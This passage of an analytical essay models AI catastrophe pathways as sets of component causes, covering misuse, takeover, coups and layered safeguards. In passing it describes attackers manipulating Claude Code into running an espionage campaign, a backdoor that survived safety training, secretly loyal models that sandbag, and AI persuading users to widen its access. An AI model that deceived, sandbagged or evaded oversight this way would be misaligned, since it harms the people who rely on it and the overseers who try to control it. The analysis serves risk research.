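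Their rules for choosing steps come close to Rothman's requirement that every component be needed. The rules leave out "nice to haves", which help an attacker but aren't necessary, and steps whose failure an earlier step already covers. Some steps can succeed in several ways, which they join with AND, OR or a third gate, CHOICE. Under CHOICE, any one method would be enough, but the attacker can try only one. A set of pies would look the same for OR and CHOICE because either method completes the step, and the two gates differ only in how likely the step is to succeed.

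### From hazard to harm in a ransomware attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateur email fraud to espionage by a leading state. The researchers chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a real difference, so the nine can't show how often AI is irrelevant.

In one ransomware scenario, a criminal group locks a company's files and steals copies, then demands money to unlock the files and keep the copies private. The actor is a group of about ten people with about $1 million, and the target is a company with 75 to 250 employees and reasonable basic security. The hazard is an AI model that can help with some steps of the attack.

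Murray and colleagues take their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, and include 11 of its 14 categories. The table combines these into five stages and adds the victim's decision to pay, which the model treats separately.

| Stage | Condition | What would break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The group finds a company with a known weakness and has the tools it needs | The company has already fixed the weakness |
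| Entry | The group gets into the network and its software runs there | The group gains no foothold, or the software is blocked |
| Spread | It gains enough control, finds the important systems, reaches them and stays in contact | Strict limits on user rights; networks divided into separate parts |
| Theft | It collects sensitive data and gets them out | The data never leave the network |
| Disruption | Locking the files stops the company from working normally | Backups that the group cannot reach |
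| Payment | The company decides to pay | Good backups, an insurer's advice or a lack of money |

The attack depends on avoiding detection, but Murray and colleagues left this out of the table because they already assume it in the other steps.

They also assume that every step is necessary, but their notes suggest that an attack could partly succeed even if some steps failed. Without stolen data, the group could still demand money to unlock the files. If the group reached only a few machines, the company would be under less pressure to pay but might still pay something. The minimal set of steps therefore depends on the outcome. Extortion by both methods requires theft and disruption, but getting any payment might require only one of them, which would make two pies, one for each. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores partial success.

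The table does not include AI. Criminal groups have met all these conditions without it, so Murray and colleagues can use past attacks to estimate the risk before AI. AI becomes a component only when a group lacks something that AI can provide. For the AI scenarios, Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they have modified a model whose weights anyone can download. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it.) Because these scenarios all include access and failed safeguards, the results can't show how much risk would remain if either were missing.

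This scenario also falls far short of a catastrophe. The group hopes for an average ransom of about $100,000, so it would need 10,000 payments to reach $1 billion, and California's definition requires the damage to come from a single incident. A closer match among the nine is an attack on a large American electricity company that cuts off about a million customers and causes billions of dollars in direct losses. The attacker in that case is one of the world's leading cyber-capable institutions, which can do more damage but has fewer gaps in its skills for AI to fill.

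### A biological attack in outline

Chin describes each pathway as a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a biological attack, the hazard is a model with dangerous biological capabilities, the event is the release of a harmful agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Before the release, somebody must obtain the model's help and then design and produce the agent. Developers can act early by limiting what the model can do, and governments and health services can act later by making a pandemic less likely or less severe.

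A biological attack differs from a cyberattack mainly because much of the work is physical. Chin points out that a cyberattack can take place entirely on computers and might eventually need no human involvement. A biological attack needs materials, equipment and somebody able to use them. It also has to get past any screening of dangerous orders, and the public health response has to be too slow or too weak to contain the harm.

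The 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, carried out without modern AI, killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the attacker had highly sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to produce the material. AI might provide that expertise to someone who lacks it. The 22 victims were still fewer than half the number in California's definition of a catastrophe, so skill and equipment were not enough to cause one.

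Writing in September 2025, Chin found no credible claims that AI models were suggesting new ways to make biological weapons. The concern was that they could make known methods easier to follow. Whether this makes AI a component of a sufficient cause depends on who is using those methods.

### Is AI help a component or a convenience?

AI was a component of an attack if it supplied something the attacker lacked, even if it did very little of the work, and only a convenience if the attacker would have succeeded just as soon without it. An AI that halves the effort of an attack is a convenience for the first attack, but it may be a component of a second one that the group would otherwise have had no time for.

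Researchers can estimate how much AI helps attackers by comparing volunteers with and without it on harmless versions of the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Over eight weeks, the volunteers worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

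Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. AI was not a necessary cause of success, since five people succeeded without it. It might still have been a component cause for some of the four who had it, but nobody can tell, because each made only one attempt, with AI.

AI looks more helpful on the smaller steps. On the task of growing cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI moderately reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

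So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would need to obtain.

A computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. It gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though this comparison somewhat favors the novices because the experts had only 15 to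 30 minutes per question. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them.

The two results are compatible if AI supplies knowledge more easily than practical skill. In the laboratory, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who had AI became less convinced over time that it was helping. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the more specialised tasks, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to notice such mistakes. So AI could complete the knowledge slice and still leave a beginner without the practical one. People who already have good laboratory skills and lack only specialist knowledge are more worrying, and neither study tested them.

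Both studies used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a lot since then. The change is easiest to measure in hacking. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. Epoch AI distinguishes between finding a weakness in software and developing an exploit, which is a way to take advantage of that weakness. An attacker needs to be able to do both.

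Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at the second. Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests and placed it roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. The evidence on finding weaknesses was harder to interpret. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws recorded for 21 major organisations was 262 percent above its 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much effort. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a software library that people had already checked heavily, including with several AI tools.

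If older models could already find enough weaknesses, exploit development may have been the scarcer ability and the component some attackers lacked. The tests don't settle this, because they measure what the model can do in a controlled setting, and a real attacker still has to choose a target, avoid detection and make use of the access. A skilled group might also have written its own exploits. Showing that AI was a component would require knowing what the same attackers could have done without it.

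### What changes when anyone can download the model?

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at developing exploits was one of the company's main reasons for avoiding a general release. The dangerous capability existed, but most potential attackers could not use it. Meanwhile, the selected organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software, which strengthens the defences an attacker would face later.

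When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can filter requests, watch for suspicious activity and close accounts. These safeguards do not always work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses despite the safeguards. (Hong and colleagues had turned off the models' safety filters, so their trial did not test whether filters help.) Still, as long as the attacker depends on the company's service, the company has a chance to intervene.

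When people can download a model's weights, they can run a copy on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they are doing. They can also alter the copy to make it less likely to refuse requests, and the developer can't recall it. A misuse catastrophe involving such a model therefore needs one fewer component, because there is no developer monitoring that has to fail. Stolen weights would have the same effect.

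Restricting a closed model works only until an open one with the same abilities appears. For some tasks this may not take long. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security company AISLE that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Exploiting a flaw is harder than recognising it, though, so open models could be able to recognise flaws well before they can exploit them.

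The pace of progress also matters. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview then exceeded that trend. If open models' capabilities doubled every 4.7 months, one half as capable as today's best closed model would reach that model's current level in less than five months. The best closed model would probably have improved by then, but an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the attack.

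### A campaign that stopped short of catastrophe

Several of these conditions came together in a campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company identified and stopped it. According to SecureWorld's news report *Anthropic* (2025), the company had high confidence that the attackers worked for the Chinese state. The attackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into doing 80 to 90 percent of the work of the intrusions. They targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that they broke into a small number of these.

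The attackers had a purpose, a capable model, a way to use it and whatever else the operation required. The safeguards failed at first, since the model did what the attackers wanted, but Anthropic's investigators later detected them. Most of the targets avoided a breach, perhaps because of their own security. The campaign differed most from a catastrophe in its intent. Spies usually want information and have good reason to avoid the attention that mass destruction would bring. Attackers who wanted destruction might have done more harm with the same access, but the campaign provides no evidence of how much damage was possible.

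It is also unclear whether AI was a component. State hackers could probably have broken into some of these organisations without it, but they might not have been able to attack 30 at once with the same number of people. If so, AI was a component of some of the intrusions and only made the others easier. The high degree of automation doesn't settle the question, because people might have been able to do the same work.

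### The misuse pie

The cyber and biological scenarios have four components in common:

- **I (intent):** A person or group wants to cause mass harm and acts on it.
- **H (help):** An AI model can give them something that they lack and could not get in time from another source.
- **R (resources):** They have everything else they need, such as money, materials, equipment and hands-on skill.
- **D (defences fail):** Screening, secured systems and emergency response neither stop the attack nor keep the damage below a catastrophe.

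They must also be able to use the model, which can happen in two ways. One is through the developer's service (C), and then oversight must fail too (O), meaning that the developer's filters and monitoring do not stop them in time. The other is through a local copy of the weights (L). With a slice for unknown conditions in each, this gives two pies:

Misuse catastrophe = IHRCODU₄ + IHRLDU₅.

Each named component seems necessary within its pie. Without intent, a disaster might still happen, but it would be an accident. Attackers without resources cannot carry out their plan. The help and resources needed depend on the attacker. A trained biologist needs less help than a beginner, and if AI gets better at guiding practical work, some of what now counts as resources (R) will count as help (H).

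Both pies include H because a misuse catastrophe involves AI by definition. An expert with enough know-how (K) could cause the same harm without AI through a third pie, IKRDU₆, as the anthrax attacker did on a much smaller scale. Making AI models less helpful to attackers would not block this third pie, while better defences would block all three. Better oversight by developers would block only the first, since attackers who could get a good enough open model could still complete the second.

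## How do deployment decisions, failed oversight and missing defences count as causes?

Several slices of the takeover and misuse pies describe what people and institutions did or failed to do, rather than the AI. Someone ran the system and gave it access, and nobody stopped it in time. Failing to stop a system is harder to treat as a cause than running it, because a failure to act isn't an event.

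### When does something missing count?

By Rothman's test, a missing handrail helped to cause the broken hip if the walker would have stayed upright with one, everything else being the same. But a heated path, a friend's arm or a town ban on winter walks would also have prevented the fall. So many absences pass the test that a causal pie could never list them all.

A missing protection counts as a cause only if somebody could feasibly have put it in place in time and it would have stopped this particular pathway. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan and knocked out its emergency power. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, lists steps that could have prevented a major accident there. The operator could have moved the emergency generators and batteries to higher ground or into watertight bunkers, made their connections to the key safety systems watertight,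 and either protected the seawater pumps that carried heat away or built a backup for them. These steps meet both conditions. The conditions exclude stricter checks on visitors, which would not have kept the water out, and a wall high enough for any conceivable wave, which was not feasible.

The number of slices depends on how the protections work together. Either higher ground or a bunker would have kept the generators dry, so a pie for wet generators needs both to be missing. But dry generators are little use if water has cut their connection to the safety systems. So an unprotected connection can complete a pie by itself, wherever the generators stand.

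Whether a protection is feasible depends on who is acting and when. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that AI systems at the level of 2010 could not cause a catastrophe, so stopping there would have been safe. They reject this as a safety proposal because the benefits of more capable systems are so large that many developers would build them anyway. A single company can't halt development worldwide, though governments acting together perhaps could. The lack of a ban on research, which Cappelen and colleagues count as a slice, therefore belongs in a pie drawn for governments but not in one drawn for a single developer. Leaving out an infeasible protection is a decision about which causes are worth listing, since the protection would still have made a difference if it had existed.

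### The same model in different settings

The sudden-takeover pie had one slice for access. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offer a finer division in a paper on loss of control from November 2025:

- **Deployment context:** what the system is for, together with the specific environment in which it runs.
- **Affordances:** the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code.
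- **Permissions:** what its developers or users authorise it to do with those affordances.

An army might use one AI system to transcribe old documents and another to select targets. Both operate in the same environment, but only the targeting system is in what Stix and colleagues call a "high-stakes" context. A malfunction there would do more damage and leave people less time to react, though it is not necessarily more likely. Affordances and permissions can also differ. A system may have access to a social media site and be allowed to read posts but not to publish them.

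Their worked example is an assistant that summarises and answers someone's email. A flaw in the model behind it sometimes makes it attach the wrong file, and the outcome to avoid is a confidential file reaching an outsider.

| Setting | Access | Is the pie complete when the flaw appears? |
|---|---|---|
| Company computer | Opens any file and sends email by itself | Yes |
| Company computer, restricted files | Opens only a folder that the user fills | No, unless the user puts a confidential file there |
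| Company computer, approval required | Opens any file, but the user approves each email | No, unless the user approves without checking |
| Computer with no confidential files | Opens any file and sends email by itself | No |

The model and its flaw are identical in all four rows. A test of the model alone could find the flaw but could not show whether it would cause a leak.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind from aviation. Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

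Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the access its task requires. The email assistant doesn't need internet access or permission to delete messages, because archiving them keeps the inbox just as tidy. But they expect such limits to weaken over time, because restricting permissions makes a system less useful and competitors may grant more. A very capable system might also persuade its users to extend its access, or extend it without them. An analyst who checks only at launch whether the access slice is filled could therefore miss it being filled later.

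Their name for the end of this process is a "state of vulnerability". An AI system then has, or could get, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something sets it off. The trigger is a malfunction, either misalignment or a "pure malfunction", in which the system simply stops working as intended. With V for the state of vulnerability, M for misalignment and P for a pure malfunction,

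Loss of control = VM + VP.

Solving alignment would remove only VM. Stix and colleagues conclude that a society in this state would probably lose control eventually, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction.

The argument does not fully support this conclusion. V means having enough of everything except a trigger, so V and a trigger are sufficient by definition. But not every malfunction is a trigger. Stix and colleagues' own example of a pure malfunction is a rare string of text that made some older GPT models explain the word "distribute", which harmed nobody. To be a trigger, a malfunction would have to push the system towards seizing or misusing its access, and most would probably just make it useless. Stix and colleagues also treat malfunction as necessary for loss of control, but they leave out gradual disempowerment (the pie WTFN), in which people become unable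 to manage without AI systems that work exactly as intended.

### Three barriers and one fault

Suppose three barriers stand between an AI system and some harm. Software pauses suspicious activity, a member of staff must approve important commands, and an outside organisation checks unusual requests before acting on them. Any one of them would prevent the harm if it worked. Let X be the system's harmful attempt, and let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be the failures of the three barriers. Then

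Harm = Xb₁b₂b₃.

This sufficient cause requires all three barriers to fail, so repairing any one of them prevents it. After an accident, the people responsible for each barrier could truthfully say that the other two also had to fail, but they could still have prevented the harm by keeping their own barrier working.

Now suppose that all three barriers rely on the same activity log, and call a fault in that log Z. Each barrier can fail by itself or because of Z, which gives

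Harm = X(b₁ + Z)(b₂ + Z)(b₃ + Z).

Multiplying this out and dropping the sets with unnecessary components leaves

Harm = Xb₁b₂b₃ + XZ.

The second pie has only two slices, X and Z. It doesn't include the barriers' separate failures, so making any barrier more reliable in itself does not change it. If the outside organisation kept its own records, Z would disable only the first two barriers, and the second pie would be XZb₃. The third barrier would then still protect against a bad log.

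*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026), a study of safety at the Large Hadron Collider, gives a formula for how much a common fault matters when there are two barriers. A common fault is one that disables every barrier at once. The same reasoning works for three barriers. If each fails 10 percent of the time when needed, and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 percent of the time. Adding a 1 percent chance of a common fault raises this to about 1.1 percent, and the common fault accounts for roughly nine-tenths of that. Dung and Mai give the two extremes for ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always failed in the same cases, all ten would fail together 10 percent of the time, the same as one technique alone.

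At Fukushima, the tsunami defeated the plant's layered protection by disabling several components at once. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the plant's engineered systems held up remarkably well even far beyond their design conditions. The weak point was the rudimentary approach to layered protection. It was based on rules such as the "single-failure criterion", which requires a plant to survive the failure of any one component.

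Sakharov distinguishes redundancy, which means having several barriers, from independence, which means that one barrier's failure doesn't make another's much more likely. Building barriers from different technologies can help make them independent but doesn't guarantee it, since two very different devices may share a power supply or a maintenance team. ATLAS, one of the collider's large detectors, has a safety system that can put equipment into a safe state independently of the software that normally runs it. The equivalent for AI would be a monitor that the monitored system could neither alter nor mislead through a shared data source.

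Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe through training and design, and tentatively found that many could fail under the same conditions. One is a sudden jump in capability, which could take a system past the level at which several of the techniques work. Another is a developer's unwillingness to accept the drawbacks of safety, such as a less capable product, so a single decision by a company's managers could remove several safeguards at once. Dung and Mai also cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, in which three standard kinds of training, even combined, failed to remove a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger.

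This comparison is theoretical, and it leaves out monitoring and governance, which differ from the techniques Dung and Mai studied and might fail in different conditions. They also argue that an unreliable technique with unusual weaknesses can add more protection than a more reliable one that fails in the same cases as the others. A developer who claims that layered safeguards are enough therefore has to show which failures the layers share, as well as how well each one works.

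Sakharov also separates barriers that prevent an event from barriers that limit its consequences. A vaccine programme that keeps a small outbreak from becoming a catastrophic pandemic does not prevent the outbreak itself, so the programme's failure is a component of the catastrophe but not of the outbreak.

### Components and risk factors

The Carnegie Endowment also considers why nobody had built the missing protections at Fukushima, and gives the Japanese nuclear regulator's lack of independence as one possible reason. That lack of independence made it more likely that the generators would be where a flood could reach them, though it did not itself cause the flooding. A condition that makes components more likely is a risk factor.

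Minimality distinguishes the components of a sufficient cause from risk factors. Suppose a government at war rushes an unsafe AI system into use and disaster follows. If the system would otherwise have stayed in the laboratory, the war was one of the disaster's causes. But a sufficient cause that includes the deployment should not also include the war, because the same system deployed in peacetime, with everything else unchanged, would have done the same harm. Once the components are in place, a risk factor makes no further difference. If it still does, the list of components is incomplete. Perhaps the war also prevented anyone from reaching the building to switch the system off, in which case "nobody could switch it off" is the missing component.

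Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine wars that do not set the great powers directly against each other, including civil wars and proxy wars. They suggest three ways in which such conflicts could make loss of control likelier:

- **Haste:** fear of losing may lead armies to deploy systems before anyone has made them safe.
- **Access:** a state short of officials and officers may let AI systems make decisions that people used to make.
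- **Weak detection:** outsiders may not see what is happening in a war zone, may not realise that an AI system is responsible, or may be unable to reach it.

In the takeover pie, haste and access affect the access slice, and weak detection affects oversight and defences. None of the three gives an AI system the skills for a takeover. Haste could leave a misaligned motive uncorrected, but the motive would still have to exist.

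Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper and attach no numbers to it. They also explain why the effect might be small or even the opposite. Armies may become more cautious in wartime, because an unpredictable weapon can be disastrous for its owner. Making AI safer may reduce its performance only slightly, and satellite images may make war zones easier to monitor. War may also add little to the pressure that competition between developers already creates. A risk factor can make one component more likely and another less likely, so estimating its overall effect requires evidence. All three routes assume that the countries and groups involved can get highly capable AI.

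Kempkey and colleagues also warn that adding up their routes as if they were separate could count the same cause more than once, because the spread of AI capabilities to more groups drives several of them. A shared driver such as a war only makes it more likely that some barriers will be weak at the same time, whereas a common fault such as a corrupted log disables every barrier that depends on the log.

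*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. A polycrisis is a set of crises that together do more harm than they would separately. Bales argues that AI could cause many kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth, and that some of these would weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. This could happen in four main ways. Inequality and unemployment could cause unrest and weaken governments. Repeated emergencies could use up money and attention, as Covid did in Britain, where at its peak the health system had little spare capacity. Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and lose interest in preventing it. Disinformation could make it hard for people to agree on what was wrong.

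For a sudden takeover, these harms are risk factors that act on several slices at once. AI systems might already hold a lot of power, so a takeover would require less skill. An attempt would also be more likely to succeed (a higher p in Carlsmith's formula), so a weaker desire for power would be enough to motivate one. The institutions responsible for oversight and defence would be slower to notice the danger and agree on a response. Someone who examined each slice separately, assuming an otherwise healthy society, would underestimate how easily they could all be present together.

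In another of Bales's routes, which closely resembles the gradual pies, the harms are part of the pathway because they make it harder for people to coordinate and take decisions back from AI systems. Whether a factor counts as a component depends on the pie. Unemployment, for example, might be only a risk factor for a sudden takeover, but it might supply the dependence slice (N) in a gradual one by leaving people without the skills to run institutions.

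Bales aims to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, and deliberately leaves out ways AI might strengthen institutions. The model therefore explains how the harms could combine, but gives little reason to expect them to outweigh the benefits.

### Accidents as a loss of control

Many safety engineers would object to starting from a list of conditions at all. In a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, an accident is a failure of control. A controller, such as an operator or a manager, keeps a process within safe limits by sending commands and receiving feedback, and relies on a mental model of how the process works. Leveson's theory is known as STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), and the method of analysis based on it as STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors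 Leading to Loss of Control*, apply both to AI. (This is Steve Barrett, not the Barrett of the fault tree.)

An analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the control loops and looks for commands that could be unsafe. A command can go wrong in four ways. For example, an operator might never give the command to shut down an AI system, give it when a hospital depends on the system, give it too late, or restart the system too soon. Finally, the analyst works out why each of these might happen. This method also limits the list of absences, because a missing action counts only if somebody in the diagram had the job of taking it.

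The method explains well how protections weaken over time. Barrett and colleagues describe a regulator who relaxes a rule because there have been no accidents, although the rule, or luck, may have prevented them. They also describe operators who know they should switch a system off but have come to depend on it. A system can also act too fast for its operators' commands to arrive in time. A pie can record the result, "oversight failed", but it can't show the feedback that gradually led to it. Leveson advises looking past the event that triggered an accident and asking why the organisation had let its controls weaken.

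Kroll and colleagues add that accidents can happen when no part has failed. The "Swiss cheese" model pictures barriers as slices of cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. They criticise it for treating failures as random. One of their examples is an algorithm that helped American hospitals decide which patients needed extra care. It used the cost of a patient's past treatment to measure how ill they were. Because Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, the algorithm underestimated their needs, even though it did what its developers had built it to do.

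This is a serious objection to lists of broken parts, but a weaker one to Rothman's model, in which any condition can be a component. The choice of cost as a measure and the unequal spending were together enough to produce the error, and removing either would have prevented it. The model doesn't provide a method for noticing such a combination beforehand. Kroll and colleagues would probably not welcome this use of their work, since they reject the study of disasters from hypothetical future AI as a distraction from the systems people already use.

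STPA lists ways to lose control, but it doesn't show which of them are sufficient together, or which one to remove to block the most pathways. It also needs a controller, and Barrett and colleagues say it is an open question whether the method would work for a superintelligence, which might be impossible to control. They studied a simple loop with a human in charge, and left out malicious people and interactions among several AI systems. They tried their framework on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and found it straightforward to apply. But they did not compare it with any other method, so the exercise can't show whether it finds hazards that a fault tree would miss.

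The two approaches can be used on the same problem. Analysts using STPA might find that operators would take an hour to shut down a system that could do its damage in a minute. That delay belongs in a pie only if a prompt shutdown would have prevented the harm, which it would not have done if copies of the system were already running elsewhere.

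## Which components do takeover and misuse share?

Both kinds of disaster need a capable AI system, a way for it to affect the world, and protections that fail. Sienicki and Sienicki arrive at much the same overlap. They write a separate function for each of four pathways to catastrophe, and three factors appear in all of them: capability, access and weak safeguards. Each function then adds factors of its own:

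| Pathway | Added factors |
|---|---|
| Autonomous misalignment | Autonomy, persistence, strategic competence, misalignment |
| Misuse | Harmful human use |
| Organisational failure | Organisational vulnerability |
| Competitive deployment | Pressure to deploy or compete |

Autonomy is the freedom to choose and carry out actions with little human intervention. Persistence is how long the activity continues, and strategic competence is the ability to anticipate how others will respond and to adapt when a plan fails.

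These factors may not be components of a sufficient cause, which would all have to be present. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how the factors combine, but they object to simply multiplying them, because a zero for any one factor would make the whole score zero. A single action could do lasting damage without any persistence, for example. They warn that the properties behind the autonomous pathway are "neither a universal checklist nor sufficient conditions for catastrophe". A factor missing from a function may still matter. Autonomy isn't in the misuse function, but an attacker could benefit from an AI that works unsupervised.

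The overlap also depends on how broadly Sienicki and Sienicki define each factor. "Weak safeguards" covers evaluation, detection, containment, monitoring, intervention and governance, so any pathway is likely to include it. If they had merged misalignment and harmful use into "harmful aims", the first two pathways would have shared a fourth factor. They kept the two separate because misalignment and harmful use have different causes and call for different interventions.

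### People who use AI to seize power

None of the four functions deals specifically with a small group that uses AI to seize power, although such a coup resembles both takeover and misuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines how a few people, or even one, could do this in an established democracy. An AI-enabled coup and an AI takeover have the same three broad steps: people build superhuman AI, somebody or something gains control of what it does, and it seizes power. But in a takeover the AI is misaligned and seizes power for itself, while in a coup it seizes power for whoever controls it. Chin uses the 1973 coup in Chile as the historical analogy for a sudden AI takeover.

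Today even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. Advanced AI could remove that check. Forethought lists three risk factors, all of which assume AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025:

- **Open loyalty:** AI systems that have replaced soldiers, officials or researchers obey one leader.
- **Secret loyalty:** AI systems appear to serve an institution but covertly work for someone else.
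- **Exclusive access:** A few people have much better AI than everyone else for planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

Although Forethought calls these risk factors, each can act as a component. The report describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. The command structure might give one leader too much control, or the systems might have a secret loyalty. A group with exclusive access might instead hack into military systems, or secretly build a force of its own. Using the letters from the misuse pies for intent (I), help from AI (H), other resources (R), failed oversight (O) and failed defences (D), and G₁, G₂ and G₃ for the three factors, this gives roughly

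Seizure of power = IHR(G₁ + G₂ + G₃)ODU₇.

The three alternatives also make one another more likely. A company head whose AI researchers openly obey him could have them make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models could then underperform for everyone else, giving him exclusive access to their full abilities.

Developers would help prevent both coups and takeover by auditing models for hidden goals, disclosing what their models can do, monitoring what the models are doing, and securing the training process against insiders. Other remedies are specific to coups, such as dividing control over military AI among several officials. Forethought also recommends sharing powerful AI widely so that no small group has it alone. This might make misuse easier, and Forethought accepts that general release may be too dangerous for some abilities.

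### Five pathways compared

The boundary between a coup and a gradual takeover is not sharp. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes a slow consolidation in which officials still sign decisions, but computing infrastructure determines which policies are possible. The paper treats this scenario separately from a coup because the scenario is probably more plausible and does not require AI systems to act together on their own.

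In the table, "required" means every version of the pathway needs the component. "Helpful" means only some versions need it, or it makes the outcome easier to reach.

| Component | Sudden takeover | Gradual takeover | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Seizure of power by a small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Required: the AI could seize power if nobody stopped it | Required: AI can do the work institutions depend on | Required: AI supplies knowledge the attackers lack | Required: AI supplies skill or labour the attackers lack | Required: AI does what the group could not do alone |
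| AI makes its own plans | Required: no person directs the attempt | Helpful: AI could act to keep its influence | Not needed: people can plan the attack | Helpful: a small group can run more attacks | Helpful: the group needs fewer people |
| Misaligned goals | Required: they supply the motive | Helpful: dependence can take their place | Not needed: the AI does what its user wants | Not needed: the AI does what its user wants | Helpful: a secret loyalty goes against most users' wishes |
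| Human intent | Not needed: the AI has the motive | Not needed: each handover can be well meant | Required: someone wants mass harm | Required: someone wants mass harm | Required: someone wants power |
| Access | Required: the AI can reach the systems it needs | Required: AI works inside institutions | Required: the attackers can use the model | Required: the attackers can use the model | Required: the group can command or alter the AI |
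| Money, equipment or authority | Helpful: the AI could work through people who have them | Not needed: institutions give up control themselves | Required: someone has to do the laboratory work | Required: attacks take computers, money and time | Required: the group needs a way to gain control of the AI |
| Institutions hand decisions to AI | Helpful: the AI starts with more power | Required: this is how it gains power | Not needed: an attack can succeed without it | Helpful: an attack can disrupt more | Helpful: AI replaces people who might refuse |
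| Oversight fails | Required: nobody stops the AI in time | Required: nobody halts the handover in time | Helpful: it matters only if the developer runs the model | Helpful: it matters only if the developer runs the model | Required: nobody stops the group misusing the AI |
| Defences fail | Required: secured systems, governments and other AIs do not stop it | Helpful: weak institutions correct mistakes more slowly | Required: screening and health services do not contain it | Required: security and backups do not contain it | Required: the army, courts and public do not stop it |

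Only capability and access are required in all five columns. The two kinds of takeover also differ a good deal. Chin rates each risk on seven dimensions, such as who causes it and how many agents are involved. A sudden loss of control matches biological misuse on five of the seven, partly because both involve a single agent and a direct path to harm, but it matches a gradual loss of control on three at most. However, these ratings describe how a disaster unfolds, and disasters with different causes can unfold in similar ways.

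### When is a component really shared?

Typhoid and cholera both spread through contaminated water, so contaminated water is a shared component, and boiling the water protects against both. Malaria and typhoid both require an infection, but "infection" is not a shared component in the same way, because the two infections are prevented differently, malaria with a mosquito net and typhoid with clean water.

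This suggests counting a component of an AI catastrophe as shared if a single change in the world would supply or remove it in both pathways. The change has to be specific. Otherwise, every component involving AI would count as shared, because switching off every computer would remove them all.

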